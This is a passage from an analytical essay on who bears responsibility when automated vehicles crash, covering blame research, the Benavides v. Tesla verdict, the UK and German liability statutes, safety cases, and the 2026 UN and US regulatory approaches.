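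One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots held the nose too high until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel the other's control stick inputs, so they didn't know that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the wing's angle to the airflow became extreme, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it made the warning start again.

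The French investigators listed poor feedback among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, no component has failed its certification, so only the pilot is left to blame.

She also sees the pattern in the Tempe crash. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charging the driver. Investigators had not yet published anything about the one-second pause or the disabled brakes.

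Calling someone a crumple zone assumes that they had little control, which has to be established in each case. Sometimes the nearest human deserves the blame. Uber's driver, for example, was watching television. Elish also chose accidents in which operators were blamed, though she discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, but only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her claim is therefore mainly about first reactions, and she limits it to public perceptions, not legal liability.

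### Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: control that leads back to a person

If blame should follow control, designers need to know what kind of control is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. One program that failed this condition appeared to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so its answers were correct until it was shown a husky in the snow. Uber's software failed in a similar way. It had a rule for pedestrians at crosswalks, but the reason for braking is that a person is in the road, wherever they cross.

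The *tracing* condition requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands the system. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely by the time of the crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a pilot should check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him act as he should in an emergency. If he can't reasonably check, responsibility moves back to the designers.

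Designers can therefore try to prevent a responsibility gap, which is more practical than looking for a culprit afterwards. But the conditions are imprecise. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that designers can't apply the account until an ambiguity in it is resolved. A driver late for work, a legislator who set the speed limit and a cyclist beside the car may also want the car to behave differently, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons should count. They accept that a system could meet their conditions and still pursue bad goals.

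Tracing has a more serious weakness. A company could train someone to understand the system and name them in its procedures, but give them no power to change the software or stop the service. Outcomes would then trace back to a person who understands the system, as the condition requires, but that person would be a moral crumple zone. Tracing also needs a condition about authority, such as Flemisch and colleagues' proposal that authority and responsibility should match.

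### Whom people blame

Elish's cases suggest that people blame the operator too readily, but the cases can't show whether people would have blamed a machine less for the same mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this with invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be human or machine. Participants used a 100-point scale to rate how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the experiments, how much each had caused the death.

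When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, whether it was the human or the machine. The gap was about 60 points in the first two experiments. The results differed when both drivers made a mistake, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failing to step in.

| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
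|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Short descriptions, compared with one-driver cars | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. The same kind of articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The second experiment shows that the difference arises because people are more lenient towards a machine when a human supervises it. A machine driving alone got 76 points, while one monitored by a human got 60 for the same error.

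The last row deserves the most weight because its sample was the largest and the only one chosen to represent the country. The 2.6-point difference in that row has a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 4.3. The effect is probably real but small, with roughly 69 points for the human and 67 for the machine. The paper's title, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, is accurate but suggests a bigger difference than most Americans seem to make.

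Awad and Levine predict that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when both driver and car err, and suggest that federal safety rules may have to make up for it. This prediction goes well beyond the survey, whose participants read a short text and did not have to listen to witnesses for days or give reasons to one another, as jurors do.

Participants in the experiments also weren't told how hard it would have been for the human to step in. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, varied this difficulty. They recruited 250 people with driving licences online and analysed the answers of 238, whose median age was 25. Each read about a partially automated car that had driven well for a long time, then suddenly prompted its driver, Robyn, to take over. She failed to do so, and the car crashed.

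Study participants judged a crash in which the driver, Robyn, was either attentive, looking for a podcast, reading news articles, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. They understood that a distracted driver would know less about the situation and be less able to prevent the crash, but they still put most of the responsibility on Robyn. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility score was 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's was 56 points lower. Those who thought Robyn less able to act didn't blame her noticeably less, and participants blamed her as much for letting her mind wander as for reading the news.

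The study can't rule out that people blame a driver somewhat less when they consider the driver less able. Its 99% interval allows for up to about 12 points less blame for a driver rated 50 points less able. The comparison of long and short distractions is also doubtful, because the driver is inattentive for "a few seconds" in the published descriptions of both the long and the short daydream.

Beckers, Abbink and colleagues consider the participants' judgement unreasonable, because long supervision itself makes people inattentive. Many participants wrote that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual what it required. This is the tracing argument about the drunk driver. It works well for someone who decides to read the news but badly for someone who daydreams, because nobody chooses to daydream and a manual can't prevent it. Most participants may not have known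 how common this is, as 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven a partially automated car, and the researchers told them nothing about the evidence on vigilance. It is unknown whether they would judge differently after hearing that evidence, which matters because experts present it in court.

### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

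Earlier Autopilot cases gave other courts little to follow. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes one that ended in a confidential settlement in 2019, and a settlement contains no finding about who was responsible. In a later case, the driver, McGee, settled, but Tesla went to trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%.

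| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tesla's share of compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Tesla's share of compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total | About $243 million |

Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled him about what Autopilot could do and had built a defective system. The jury accepted part of each case. It blamed the driver more, as Awad and Levine would predict, giving him twice as much responsibility as the company. But it also made Tesla pay punitive damages, which doesn't fit the leniency towards carmakers that Awad and Levine expected from their survey. One verdict can't show whether juries in general follow either prediction.

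Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal raises two main disputes.

One issue in the appeal of the $243 million verdict against Tesla is whether a carmaker must protect others from a driver who ignores the instructions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups oppose any duty to adopt non-standard safety features. Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, reports that a manufacturers' association says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, reports that the victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver,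 McGee, and that defects contributed to the crash.

Engineers also consider whether inattention is foreseeable when they do a hazard analysis, and by 2018 NHTSA's analysts no longer assumed that drivers would pay attention. Inattention was therefore foreseeable a year before the Key Largo crash, which favours the plaintiffs. But foreseeability doesn't establish that a better attention check would have stopped the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator while he reached for his phone.

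The other dispute is about the size of the award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. This confuses how badly a company behaved with how much of the crash it caused, since a company can behave badly and still have caused the smaller part. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asks the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would be about $128 million. If it were based on the victims' full losses of about $129 million, which include the driver's share, it would be more than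 the jury awarded.

*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November 2026, more than seven years after the crash, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness.

### Statutes that name someone in advance

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by deciding before any crash who is responsible for what. Marvin Tort, a columnist for the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, gives a reason a country might do this. Philippine traffic law assumes that every car has a human driver, so the person in the seat would be blamed even if the car had parked itself.

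The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 removes that assumption for cars approved as self-driving. The person in the driving seat becomes a *user in charge*, who generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. An *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The user must stay fit to drive, must not use a handheld phone, and must take over when the car issues a *transition demand*. If the user hasn't taken over when the allotted time runs out, the protection ends. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

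When liability shifts to the entity, the regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right or withdraw its authorisation, but the company doesn't stand trial for careless driving. Under a British law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and may then recover the cost from whoever was responsible.

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor may be far away and doesn't have to watch constantly. Germany also kept an older rule that makes a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, liable for injuries without proof of fault. For automated driving, the law caps this liability at 10 million euros per crash for deaths and injuries. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

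Suppose an approved car is driving itself through a town with its owner in the driver's seat. It fails to detect a cyclist and injures her without first signalling anyone for help.

| | Negligence and product law alone | UK | Germany (driverless operation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist first | Whoever she can show was at fault or made a defective car | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault |
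| The owner in the seat | Liable if a reasonable person would have watched the road | Protected from prosecution for the driving | A passenger while the car drives, but liable as keeper |
| The company behind the system | Liable if she proves a defect | Answers to the regulator; the insurer can seek its money back | Liable for a defect; the insurer can seek its money back |
| A remote person | Liable if careless | No part in this crash | Not at fault, since the car never asked |

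If the car had instead issued a transition demand in good time and the owner had slept through it, the owner could face prosecution in Britain. The time the demand allows therefore determines who bears the risk of slow reactions. Some people take much longer than most to take over, so a short limit would make them legally responsible before they could reasonably have acted. In driverless operation in Germany, the car would have to reach a minimal risk condition without its passenger's help.

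If a remote supervisor had wrongly approved the manoeuvre, as the assistant in Austin responded wrongly to a Waymo query, German law would already have defined that supervisor's duties. Defined duties make responsibility easier to trace, but they also make the supervisor an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. Insurance protects the supervisor's savings but offers no protection against a criminal charge over a decision made from a poor camera image.

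In both countries an insurer pays the cyclist however these facts turn out, which is the main advantage over a case like Benavides. The insurer and the company can argue about the software afterwards.

These rules depend on knowing who was driving. Tort calls for cars to record when the system was on and when it signalled for help, in a form that courts and insurers can read. Even a perfect record won't help a driver who was mistaken about the mode, like those in NHTSA's Autopilot files who accidentally switched off automated steering. Someone who did this in a self-driving car in Britain, and believed the system was still on, might lose the legal protection without noticing.

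Partial automation falls outside both schemes because the driver has to supervise it constantly. A crash like McGee's would still lead to a dispute about the driver's care and the car's design, although an ordinary motor insurer might pay the victims much sooner. The new statutes therefore do least for drivers who use partial automation. In Beckers and colleagues' survey, people blamed these drivers for failing at a task while recognising that it was difficult.

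## Safety cases and approval rules

In Britain and Germany, the special liability rules apply only to cars that the authorities have approved for automated driving. Before approving a car, officials must weigh hazard analyses, proofs, simulator experiments and road records, which measure different things and don't combine into a single score. Manufacturers bring this evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

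### What goes into a safety case

The table shows a small part of a safety case for a steer-by-wire car with two steering channels.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that could turn out to be false | The car loses all steering less than once in 100 million hours |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | Either channel can steer alone, and the two rarely fail together |
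| Evidence | Results from analysis, tests or use | Component failure records, common mode analysis, fault injection |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes for granted | Drivers switch the car off every few hours, so the self-test soon finds a dead channel |
| Doubt | A way in which the argument could fail | Water in a shared connector could disable both channels |

The engineers have to answer each doubt with a design change or more evidence, or record it as a remaining risk. In this case they could give each channel its own connector.

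A safety case for a whole vehicle starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until evidence can support each. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) does this for cars that follow instructions in ordinary language. The case must show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones, and the argument then divides further by hazard, scenario or mode. The broad claim also depends on what counts as harm. For low-speed automated vehicles, the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) includes harms that don't involve a collision, such as fires, assaults on board, and injuries from hard braking or a moving door.

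Narrow claims are easier to check, but their uncertainties accumulate, so a reviewer who finds each one convincing may still have good reason to doubt the broad claim they support. Suppose the broad claim depends on 20 narrower ones, and engineers are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is about 36%.

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, lists topics that a company's safety case must address, such as maintenance and the behaviour of passengers. The standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, and Phil Koopman led the drafting. It requires an assessment by someone independent of the developers, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or require a driving test.

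UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that check particular claims in the safety case while the vehicle is in use. If the case assumes that the car will detect a dead steering channel within a few hours, the company measures the detection time in customers' cars. A late detection rarely causes a crash, but it shows that the company needs to correct its argument before one happens.

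Koopman and Widen argue that a low crash rate isn't enough by itself. They also want companies to avoid shifting risk on to vulnerable people and driving in ways that would be negligent in a human. A fleet could, for example, cut total deaths from 100 to 60 while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30. Waymo's injury figures show no such shift, but its cars did drive past stopped school buses, which is unacceptable however rarely the cars crash.

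### The UN rules of June 2026

UNECE's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The rules cover Level 3 and above and come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with *type approval*, where an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law.

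Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

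China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the standard applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to the site's *ADS* (2026), China's delegate had told the UN working party that the national rules would build on the draft template and add more detailed provisions.

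Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main duties in the draft template. A manufacturer has to do the following:

1. Run a *safety management system*, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until long after sale. Auditors inside and outside the company check it.
2. Define the system's operational design domain.
3. Test the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulator's results are credible.
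4. Write a safety case arguing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The authority assesses it and may ask for demonstrations or more tests.
5. Monitor the cars in service, report safety-relevant events, and equip each car to record data about its automated driving.

Simulation, track tests and public-road tests compensate for one another's weaknesses. Track tests use real tyres, which a simulator can only model, and public-road tests include people who behave in ways nobody planned.

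Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, manufacturers should test with people who resemble the expected users, not just with engineers, and should justify the number of participants statistically. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS with its own test pilots would not have met this standard. For tests of the system's fallback, however, the European Commission proposed removing the mention of statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The authority's confirmatory tests may take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain.

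The rules have gaps where driverless fleets have already had trouble. The working group left remote assistance for later, so the rules don't settle how many assistants a fleet needs or how to check their answers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out that the text doesn't require a report when a car stops in an unsafe place, because the car has technically reached its *mitigated risk condition*, the UN's name for a minimal risk condition. Authorities could miss the kind of stop that blocked an ambulance in San Francisco, unless it counts as another reportable event. The working group has since sought authority to amend both texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

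### Why the UN set few pass marks

The UN template requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical performance limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, explaining that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. According to the European Union's earlier rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that performance tests need support from the manufacturer's documents.

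That reasoning is sound, because a fixed list of tests covers a tiny share of the situations a car will meet, and developers can tune a system to pass the list. A slow shuttle and a motorway lorry also need different tests. But without fixed tests, approval depends largely on what the authority accepts as a good argument.

Whether an automated car meets the benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" can depend on how cautious that driver is assumed to be. For example, if a pedestrian steps out 33 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 7.5 m/s² hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. A driver with the same reactions who saw the pedestrian near the kerb and had already slowed to 50 km/h stops 3.5 metres short. An automated car that hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h does better than the first driver and far worse than the second. Proposed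 guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the benchmark and does not treat any method as better than another. A manufacturer could therefore choose the easier comparison, and it would be up to the authority to spot this.

Consumer advocates and carmakers both object to this benchmark. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that it needs objective criteria, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American industry association, said that nobody can yet measure it. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to verify the safety case, which could otherwise become an "unreviewed self-attestation", but the Alliance opposes review before sale in the United States. It argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth, and that the draft doesn't say whether reviewers must come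 from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if they approve a dangerous system.

These are fair questions, but they are reasons to train reviewers and define their role. Without reviewers, the company that profits from a launch decides alone whether its own safety argument is good enough.

The Alliance also calls the ban on causing collisions unachievable, but the ban covers only collisions that the system causes, and SAE has proposed a workable interpretation. If the system contributed to a crash during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the cause and show before approval that it had dealt with that cause.

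More seriously, the Alliance fears that victims' lawyers will use a company's internal safety analyses against it in American courts, and asks for protection. A safety case is useful only if engineers write down their doubts, and fear of a lawsuit could discourage them. But full protection would deprive victims of evidence about what the company knew, which they may need to prove a defect.

### Self-certification in the United States

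No American authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates and seeks recalls if a defect appears later. By law, those standards must be objective, so a manufacturer can find out in advance whether a car passes. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that votes for a UN regulation of this kind is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, but may give written notice that it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the proposed regulation into its own rules.

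NHTSA has begun by removing obstacles. Its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 federal standards apply to unconventional vehicles. On 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote, the agency proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that have no manual controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, but testers would measure it from when the system sends its electronic braking command instead of when a foot presses the pedal. Onboard systems would have to control the brakes, so a vehicle that could brake only on a signal from outside would not comply.

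Some tests don't make sense for a vehicle without a driver. According to The Brake Report (2026), the current test limits the force on the pedal to between 65 and 500 newtons, and the proposal would replace this with the manufacturer's own specification. The stopping test doesn't measure whether the car will brake when it should. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* acknowledges this and says the agency is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles drive.

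Those requirements would test "behavioral competencies". NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. Morrison also said that headlines about scrapping a steering-wheel rule were misleading, because federal standards refer to a steering wheel only indirectly and don't require one.

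Fixed tests would give manufacturers certainty and the public a minimum standard, but they aren't enough on their own. If a car succeeds in all 300 runs of a school-bus test, its failure rate is probably below 1%. If 3,000 such cars each met one stopped bus a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean 30 cars illegally passing a bus every day.

NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme in which companies would have reported more data and used independent assessors in return for possible exemptions. Industry groups had said the burden outweighed the benefit, and the agency expected few companies to join. No federal rule currently requires a company to write a safety case, or anyone to review one, before its driverless cars carry passengers.

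### Rules for steering and for watching the driver

Steering rules combined fixed tests with a reasoned argument long before 2026. Under UN Regulation No. 79, a car with fully powered steering must still complete 24 figures of eight at 10 km/h after the energy source for its steering controls fails. Each loop is 40 metres across, so the energy reserve must last for about six kilometres, or 36 minutes.

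An annex to the regulation covers electronic control systems but sets no performance limits for them. The manufacturer describes what the system does, how its parts connect, and how it stays safe after a fault. Testers can then simulate failures in individual units and check that the car responds as documented. This works well for faults that someone can list, but a reviewer who sees only the manufacturer's list may overlook faults that are missing from it.

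China's new steering standard includes a warning about an ageing energy store, a fault drivers could otherwise miss because a car with a weak reserve steers normally until the main supply fails.

UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, relies heavily on the driver. It accepts that a system may not follow every country's traffic rules, and the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this" (EUR-Lex text). In a safety case, this would be an assumption, and Volvo's test-track experiments suggest it is weak.

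In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed an extension that lets such systems start manoeuvres themselves, with hands off the wheel on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that the main safeguard, a check that the driver is looking ahead, can't show whether the driver is thinking about the road. The council campaigns for stricter rules, but the Volvo results support it on this point.

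The European Union has also required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. In practice, a camera follows the driver's eyes (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*). Above 50 km/h, the system must warn a driver who looks away for about 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 107 metres. It can detect a driver reading a phone, but not one who watches the road and expects the car to brake.

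### One car in three steps

Suppose a manufacturer starts with an ordinary car and removes the steering column, then adds lane keeping, and finally removes the driver.

| Step | What it must show afresh | Earlier evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the column | Steering survives any single fault, the artificial feel reveals lost grip, and the car stops safely if all steering fails | The long record of steel columns, and the argument that a car without power assistance can still steer | Common mode analysis, model checking, fault injection, tests of ordinary drivers on slippery tracks |
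| Add lane keeping | The driver can overrule it, it switches off safely, and drivers keep watching | Controllability ratings for drivers with both hands on the wheel, and tests of steering feel without lane-keeping forces | STPA, experiments with unprepared drivers, months of filmed use |
| Remove the driver | The car perceives, decides and obeys the law, stops safely by itself, and gets help when it asks | Everything that relied on a driver's reactions, including crash records of supervised cars | Simulation, supervised road tests, emergency drills, fleet crash rates |

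**Removing the steering column.** Total loss of steering should be too rare to measure before sale, but faults in a single channel are common enough to count soon afterwards. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 100,000 cars driven 300 hours a year will have about 600 single-channel faults a year. If the company counts 2,000, its failure-rate evidence is wrong, and it can act before many cars lose both channels. Ageing remains the weakest part of the safety case. Heat and vibration chambers can speed up ageing, but only experience will show whether they reproduce the effects of ten winters.

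**Adding lane keeping.** Regulation No. 79 limits the force a driver needs to override lane keeping to 50 newtons at the steering wheel's rim. In a car without a steering column, testers also have to check that the front wheels respond, because software could let the steering wheel turn while the front wheels keep following the lane. The steering wheel's motor also produces both road feel and lane-keeping nudges, and a driver may mistake one for the other. ISO's steer-by-wire standard doesn't cover this combination, so the company needs experiments in which the system fails after a long uneventful stretch. It also needs to observe drivers over months, because drivers in the IIHS and MIT trial became less engaged as the weeks passed.

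Removing the driver removes the need for steering feel, an override and a distraction camera. But it also leaves nobody to act on the amber light that warned of a first steering fault, so the car must decide whether to finish the trip or stop. Under SAE's proposed guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), cars must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave their operational design domain, whether or not they have a person ready to take over.

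Road tests with a safety driver can't directly show how the car would perform without one. Each time the driver steps in, engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. The company should also rehearse a power cut in which hundreds of cars request help at the same time.

Real crash rates are the last evidence to become available, but a small fleet can provide some of them quickly. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A new fleet that drove 800,000 miles in similar places without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving 150 miles a day could cover that distance in under two months. A similar test for deaths takes 275 million miles. An authority could therefore approve a small fleet on narrow terms and allow more cars as the evidence grows, provided the first safety case is strong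 enough to justify exposing the public.

### When an update changes an approved car

An authority approves the software it examined, but the manufacturer may replace it a month later. UN Regulation No. 156 uses an identification number to link a car's software to its approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a revision makes this number mandatory for updates after registration. Manufacturers may apply for a new approval for the changed software, and authorities should avoid repeating tests where possible.

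It is hard to decide which tests to repeat after a component changes. A good safety case helps because engineers can use it to trace the component to every claim that depends on it. But they can easily miss these links, as the updates behind Waymo's school-bus fault and the A320 recall suggest. The effects of retraining a neural network are even harder to contain, because retraining can change the network's response to any image.

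Some kinds of evidence also take more time and effort to renew than others. The Scania proofs ran in seconds, and a simulator can repeat old scenarios overnight. Experiments on surprise need new drivers each time. Road experience takes longest to collect. A million cars driven 300 hours a year accumulate 25 million hours in a month. If the manufacturer updates them monthly, a month without a failure shows only that the failure rate for that version is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is twelve times the ASIL D target. To count the earlier months, the manufacturer has to argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

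Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few cars first. Thirty robotaxis that each drive 150 miles a day cover 4,500 miles daily, so a fault that appears once in 50,000 miles would take about 11 days to show up on average. A weekend trial would probably miss it. A trial held entirely during the school holidays, however long, would miss a fault that appears only around school buses.

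In the United States, a manufacturer can send an update without approval, and NHTSA intervenes if the update creates a defect. The Alliance does not want companies to need full recertification each time they slightly extend a system's operational design domain. That is reasonable when the extension adds a street similar to those already covered, but less so when it adds snow in a city for the first time. The UN working group still lists thresholds for system updates as future work.
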